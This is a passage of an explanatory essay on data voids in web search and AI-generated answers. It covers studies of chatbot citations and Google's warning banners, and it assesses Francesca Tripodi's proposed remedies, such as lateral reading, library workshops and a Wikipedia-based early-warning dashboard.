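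The result comes from one product at one time. Rutherford's team picked Perplexity because the free version of ChatGPT could not search the web when they started, though it gained that ability during the experiment. Rutherford also says that Google tended to withhold AI summaries on topics with a data void or a link to misinformation, but that this policy was shifting. In Grossman and colleagues' figures from December 2025, Google's AI Overviews appeared for only 8% of trending queries, where reliable coverage may not exist yet, but for 94% of political ones.

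### The pages behind an answer

Readers can correct misplaced trust if they can see where an answer came from, but an answer may have no sources. When Amani and colleagues sent the same 1,000 prompts to four models released between February and May 2026, GPT-5.3-chat searched the web for 140 of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 825. More searching did not always produce better answers, and for Claude the effect on quality was mixed.

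The pages a chatbot cites may not support everything it says. The researchers broke answers into single claims and checked each one against the pages the chatbot had cited, then against those it had retrieved but not cited. For ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, between 14% and 53% of claims had support only in uncited pages, depending on the platform and setting. At least another 15 to 20% had no support in any page the chatbot had retrieved, and these claims were the least accurate.

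One limitation of these figures is that language models did the checking, although they agreed with human reviewers 93% of the time on a sample. Another is that a page can support a claim without being the chatbot's source for it, since the model may have learned the same fact in training. Invented links, a well-known fault of early chatbots, made up only 1 to 2% of citations. The bigger problem now is real links that account for only part of the answer.

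How much a chatbot reveals about its sources seems to depend heavily on how its maker designed it. In the donated conversations, DeepSeek cited 34% of the pages it retrieved and Grok under 2%. Leaving out irrelevant pages is sensible, but that can hardly explain the whole difference. Grok-4.3 cited about 26% when the researchers used it through its programming interface instead of the app, though the prompts were also different.

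This fits the forecast Tripodi gave in October 2025 for UNC's *Carolina researchers share AI work, predictions*. Asked how AI would affect her field over the next decade, she rejected the idea that it is "taking over" and said its future depends more on how corporations and governments invest in "human infrastructure" than on the technology. She made no specific prediction about search. Her lab is studying how people come to trust information that generative AI has selected, and which sources AI Overviews rely on.

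Google argues that its summaries lead people to sources. Liz Reid, its head of Search, wrote in *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks* (2025) that AI Overviews show more links than the old results page did and display their sources prominently. She said that total clicks to websites had stayed "relatively stable" over the previous year, and that visits in which people did not quickly return to Google had risen slightly.

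Reid's post gives no underlying numbers, and Google has an interest in reassuring publishers. Reid also says that people are searching more than ever, which weakens the argument, because if searches rise while clicks stay level, the average search leads to fewer clicks. Outside evidence is mixed. The Italian trade publication Spot and Web, in *Google, l'intelligenza artificiale e il futuro dei lettori* (2026), reports both a US experiment in which Google's AI answers sent traffic to websites and international research that found falling visits to publishers.

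Clicks are also an imperfect measure of checking. Someone may click a link to buy a product, or check an answer without opening any of its links, as many of Rutherford's participants did when they checked Perplexity's answer on Google. They trusted Google because they felt they knew how it worked. But checking on Google is now less independent of AI than it was, because about half of the ordinary queries in Grossman and colleagues' sample returned an AI Overview above the links.

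## Tripodi's proposals and the evidence on similar remedies

Tripodi expects data voids will always exist, so her remedies concern the people who search them and those who could fill them in time. She developed most of these ideas for conventional search engines.

### Dogs, cats and the starting query

When someone at her 2024 talk asked what she wanted from the librarians in the room, Tripodi asked for workshops on how search works. Tripodi and Moeller describe an exercise she uses with children, in which she searches for "dogs are the best" and then "cats are the best". Google returns valid points for both, because it matches the words it receives. A librarian can use the same idea to tell adults to look at their starting point before they search about an election, without taking a side. Tripodi thinks this matters because some librarians have precarious funding and jobs and don't want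 to seem political.

Tripodi did her main research on the subject in Montana in November 2021. In *Libraries Combating Disinformation*, Tripodi, Stevenson and colleagues (2023) describe interviewing six librarians at an urban, a rural and a tribal library, and two university extension educators. They also gave search tasks to 15 library patrons. One task was to judge a website about the minimum wage that belonged to the Employment Policies Institute, whose staff work for a public affairs firm that lobbies for restaurants and hotels.

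Most patrons stayed on the site, read its "About" page and looked at its design. They often found it credible, even when they disagreed with it. In another task, a patron trusted a student's essay over a Wikipedia page because the essay's address ended in .edu. Patrons without fast internet at home searched much like everyone else.

Tripodi and colleagues recommend lateral reading, which means leaving a page and opening new tabs to find out who is behind it, as professional fact-checkers do. They cite an experiment in which ten fact-checkers judged websites faster and more accurately than ten historians and 25 Stanford undergraduates. They also cite classroom studies in which a few short lessons usually increased the number of students who could read laterally.

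There is much less evidence for adults in libraries. The team made a short video, a 45-minute course for mobile phones and a game about an influencer who keeps posting falsehoods. In Montana they showed people only the video, to get feedback. Viewers found "lateral reading" a useful phrase but insisted that they already did it, although they had not done so in the search tasks they had just completed. Nobody measured whether the video changed how they searched.

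The librarians foresaw practical obstacles. They doubted patrons would come to a class, since most patrons preferred staff to do things for them. The head of the rural library avoided medical and legal topics in case patrons took her help as advice. An urban librarian said that even asking someone about their search could end in screaming. Several thought their own fact-checking skills were out of date. Tripodi and colleagues therefore suggest training librarians first, and having them teach a method instead of arguing about particular claims.

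The evidence also doesn't match the proposal. The dogs-and-cats exercise teaches that wording steers results, but the classroom studies support lateral reading. The Montana study included a task about search terms, but its findings are almost entirely about how patrons judged websites. Lateral reading can also fail in a data void. Someone who left a dubious article to search for Nellie Ohr would at first have found more articles like it. The earlier CSMaP study of Google searches that Kylan Rutherford mentioned to Siegel Family Endowment found this kind of harm.

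Both lessons need changes for AI answers. A chatbot may respond to "cats are the best" by saying it is a matter of taste, which would hide how wording still influences answers on harder subjects. Lateral reading starts from a page with an identifiable owner, but an AI answer may combine several pages, so the reader first has to work out which page supports which sentence.

One of Tripodi's current projects may help with this. According to the University of Exeter's *UK-US research project launched*, she is a co-investigator on a two-year study of Wikipedia and generative AI, and the team plans a video to teach young people search skills suited to AI. Her university is also running a study, led by Diane Kelly, on how public libraries can support AI literacy. It will continue until 2028 (Price, 2026, *UNC-Chapel Hill Launches Statewide Study on Libraries and Generative AI*).

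### A dashboard for new voids

Tripodi also wants to find voids sooner. She says that journalists are good at filling a void once they know someone is exploiting it, but that the critical moment is when people first become curious about a topic. Her Search Prompt Integrity and Learning Lab has been studying whether Wikipedia could provide an early warning. Wikipedia's editors tag vandalism and argue over contested phrases, and a burst of this activity might show that a fight over a name or phrase has begun. In 2024, she said her goal was a dashboard that librarians, journalists and technologists could watch.

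As of December 2026, there is no public sign that the lab has built the dashboard. The University of Exeter's list of planned outputs for the new project includes guidance for policymakers, companies and Wikipedia editors, but no dashboard. Flores Saviaga, Feng and Savage have built a comparable system, described in *Datavoidant*, that helps independent journalists find and address political data voids in underrepresented communities.

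Wikipedia may be an unreliable warning system for propaganda. A newly coined phrase has no article to vandalise, and Tripodi's own research on women's biographies shows that editors often contest pages for reasons unrelated to propaganda, which would cause false alarms.

*Data Void Exploits*, by Mannino, Garcia and colleagues, bears on how much an early warning would help. It assumes that defenders already know which keywords to watch, the information a dashboard would provide. The researchers first reconstructed the Nellie Ohr case by limiting Google searches to pages from before each of a series of dates. They used ChatGPT-3.5 to sort the results into pages that supported the conspiracy theory, countered it or were irrelevant. They then scored each page as 1 divided by its rank, so a page in first place counted four times as much as one in fourth.

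Pages supporting the theory filled the void first. Rebuttals then climbed too, and the two sides alternated until the results settled after about two years. Rebuttals did best when major news organisations were debunking the story and searches for it were peaking. The reconstruction is approximate because date-limited searches do not recover exactly what people saw at the time, but it supports Tripodi's view that the early period matters most.

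The researchers then simulated the contest as a game between a "disinformer" and a "mitigator", each with a fixed pool of pages. On every turn, each side could add one page, and a search engine ranked everything again. Wikipedia stood in for the web, and the four contests were between ordinary subjects:

- rationalism and empiricism
- optimism and pessimism
- classical and Keynesian economics
- declarative and procedural programming languages

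In the early stages, a mitigator who published the most relevant and influential pages first did better 95% of the time than one who chose pages at random. The figure does not measure how often the mitigator outranked the disinformer. A version of the strategy that also considered cost had lower costs in the first turns. The practical advice that defenders who find a void should publish their strongest pages first is sensible but modest. Neither side's pages were propaganda, and the simulation did not model readers or their beliefs.

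Search rank also matters differently when the user sees one written answer. If the system uses pages from both sides and weighs them well, one good rebuttal may be enough, even if it ranks third. If the system relies on one page, as Google's answer about eating rocks did, a rebuttal ranked second may have no effect. A chatbot that answers without searching cannot use a new page until its maker trains it on newer text.

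The kind of AI product also seems to matter. *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) reports on a test by NPR and NewsGuard in which chatbots mostly debunked foreign falsehoods and spread them uncritically less often than search engines did. AI summaries above search results did worse. Filling a void may therefore help chatbot users more than people who read only the summary.

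### Google's disappearing banners

A search engine can also warn people that its results are poor. Google has introduced three warning banners, for results that are low-quality, a poor match for the query or changing rapidly. *Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search* (Robertson, Williams and colleagues, 2025) tested them with 1.4 million queries from social media posts that prompted people to search for something. Such posts are a form of strategic signalling, which makes the sample unusually relevant to Tripodi's work.

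The researchers ran every query in October 2023, March 2024 and September 2024. About 1% produced a banner each time, and nearly all the banners warned that the results were a poor match for the query. The banner for low-quality results, which matters most for propaganda, appeared on 0.021% of queries in the first round, 0.015% in the second and none in the third. The average quality score of the websites in the results had barely changed, from 0.782 to 0.792, so Google had probably discontinued the banner.

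The low-quality banner was inconsistent even before it disappeared. The team repeated the 301 queries that had produced it in the first round, running them 73 times at intervals of roughly four hours. On average, 3.2% of the queries that showed the banner at one check had lost it by the next. The banner also never appeared when a query limited the results to one website, so someone could direct people to search for "deep state" on the conspiracy site Infowars without triggering a warning.

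Robertson and colleagues trained a model to recognise results like the ones Google had flagged, and identified 29 to 58 times as many low-quality voids as low-quality banners. That ratio is uncertain because the model learned from Google's inconsistent decisions, but a simpler count based on website quality gave similar totals. By either method, such voids made up roughly 1% of results pages or less, and most of them carried no warning.

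Google's help page *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews* has a general notice that "AI responses may include mistakes". Because this notice applies to every answer, it cannot help a reader tell a well-supported answer from one based on a single joke. A more specific warning could work better in an AI answer than above a list of links, because the system could put it in the first sentence, where people would read it. The system could also decline to answer. Both options depend on the system detecting that its sources are weak, which the system behind Google's banners did only occasionally.

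### Showing where an answer came from

Tripodi does not appear to have proposed a technical system for recording provenance, or where information came from. Her lab's research comes closest. In UNC Endeavors' *Rethinking AI Responsibility* (2025), she says that Anna Beers, a postdoctoral researcher in the lab, is auditing the citations in AI Overviews and has found that they often lead to free sources such as Wikipedia, Reddit and YouTube. Tripodi worries that AI tools amplify the biases in such material.

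Strauss, Yang and colleagues (2025) make more specific proposals in *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results*, which analysed about 14,000 conversations with AI systems that can search the web. They want companies to record searches in a standard format and disclose the full search traces and citation logs. A company's partial records can mislead outsiders. For example, GPT-4o seemed to leave few relevant pages uncited, but the researchers attribute this to OpenAI's selective disclosure of its logs.

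Full logs would help researchers more than ordinary readers, because hardly anyone would read a log to check an answer about dinner or a rash. Researchers could use the logs to see whether a chatbot had replaced a patient's words with the wrong medical term, or had found a good rebuttal and left it out of its answer.

In February 2021, Google introduced "About this result", a panel designed for ordinary readers. They open it by clicking the three dots beside a link, and it shows a short description of the website from Wikipedia if there is one. This saves them some of the work of lateral reading. However, Lu and Mustafaraj (2023), in *Identifying the Gaps in the Coverage of Web Domains in Wikipedia*, found a Wikipedia link for only 39% of the websites they checked in results about the 2022 US elections, and 37% in results about gender expression and domestic violence. The share was 68% in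 a smaller set about Supreme Court decisions, where most of the websites were news organisations.

Readers most need help with obscure websites, which are probably also the most likely to lack a Wikipedia page. The panel therefore has the same weakness Tripodi sees in other systems built on Wikipedia. Lu and Mustafaraj add that most users did not know the panel existed.

Google's newer labels are easier to see. In May 2026, Google announced in *New ways to find your favorite sources and original content* that AI Overviews and its chatbot-like AI Mode would label links from websites the user had already chosen as "Preferred Sources". It also extended a "Highly Cited" badge to more articles on the results page.

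The first label reflects the reader's own preferences. Someone who trusts only partisan sites can choose them and then see them marked as preferred, which is close to the mirror that Tripodi describes. The second label could help readers find original reporting, but citation is a poor measure of accuracy. The sites that promoted the Nellie Ohr story linked to one another heavily, so Google would have to discount such links.

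Making sources more visible may also lead people to trust an answer without checking it. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025) reports an experiment in which adding citations to a chatbot's answers significantly increased users' trust in them. This increase in trust is good only if the cited pages support the whole answer.

### Who should do the work?

One objection to search literacy is that it leaves users to protect themselves from a problem that they did not create and that companies can profit from. The objection is stronger for AI answers, because even skilled users cannot inspect searches that a chatbot keeps hidden. Tripodi's emphasis on people's own keywords can seem open to this objection. In an episode of CITAP's podcast *Does Not Compute*, she said that leaving Google does not solve the problem, because keywords shape the results on every search engine. That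 is a good reason to teach people about keywords, but it does not make users responsible for how companies rank pages or sell advertisements.

At the 2024 talk, Tripodi agreed with an audience member that the monetisation of search is a problem and said that money remains one of its main drivers. She pointed to journalists' findings that Google had sold millions of dollars of advertising to crisis pregnancy centers. She thinks this makes libraries more important, because they help people with information outside a market that corporate interests dominate. But she did not propose any change to how search companies make money, and relying more on libraries would give more work to librarians who are already short of time and security.

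In the UNC Endeavors interview, she gives more of the responsibility to institutions. She says companies should develop AI cautiously instead of rushing to make money from it. She was disappointed that the United States still lacked real data privacy laws, and she objected to a federal budget bill that she said would stop states from regulating data. She also says universities should teach students to use AI responsibly and to improve it.

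Tripodi does some of this teaching herself, in a master's course on governance, bias and ethics in data science and AI. She asks students to apply the idea behind doctors' Hippocratic Oath to data science, since most people cannot check a data scientist's mathematics. The course covers Buddhist, Confucian, Islamic and Hindu thought as well as Western theories, and applies them to subjects such as policing, health and employment. It may influence what future data scientists notice, but a graduate who joins a search company may have no say over what it releases.

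Legal liability puts more direct pressure on companies. In 2026, Techdirt reported that a regional court in Munich had issued a temporary injunction against Google over AI Overviews that falsely linked two publishers to scams. The court treated the Overviews as Google's own words, partly because they made connections that appeared in none of the linked sources. This gives Google a reason to check its answers before anyone reads them, at least when they are about people or companies that can sue. A ruling like this doesn't cover bad advice that defames nobody, such as an Overview telling someone to eat rocks.
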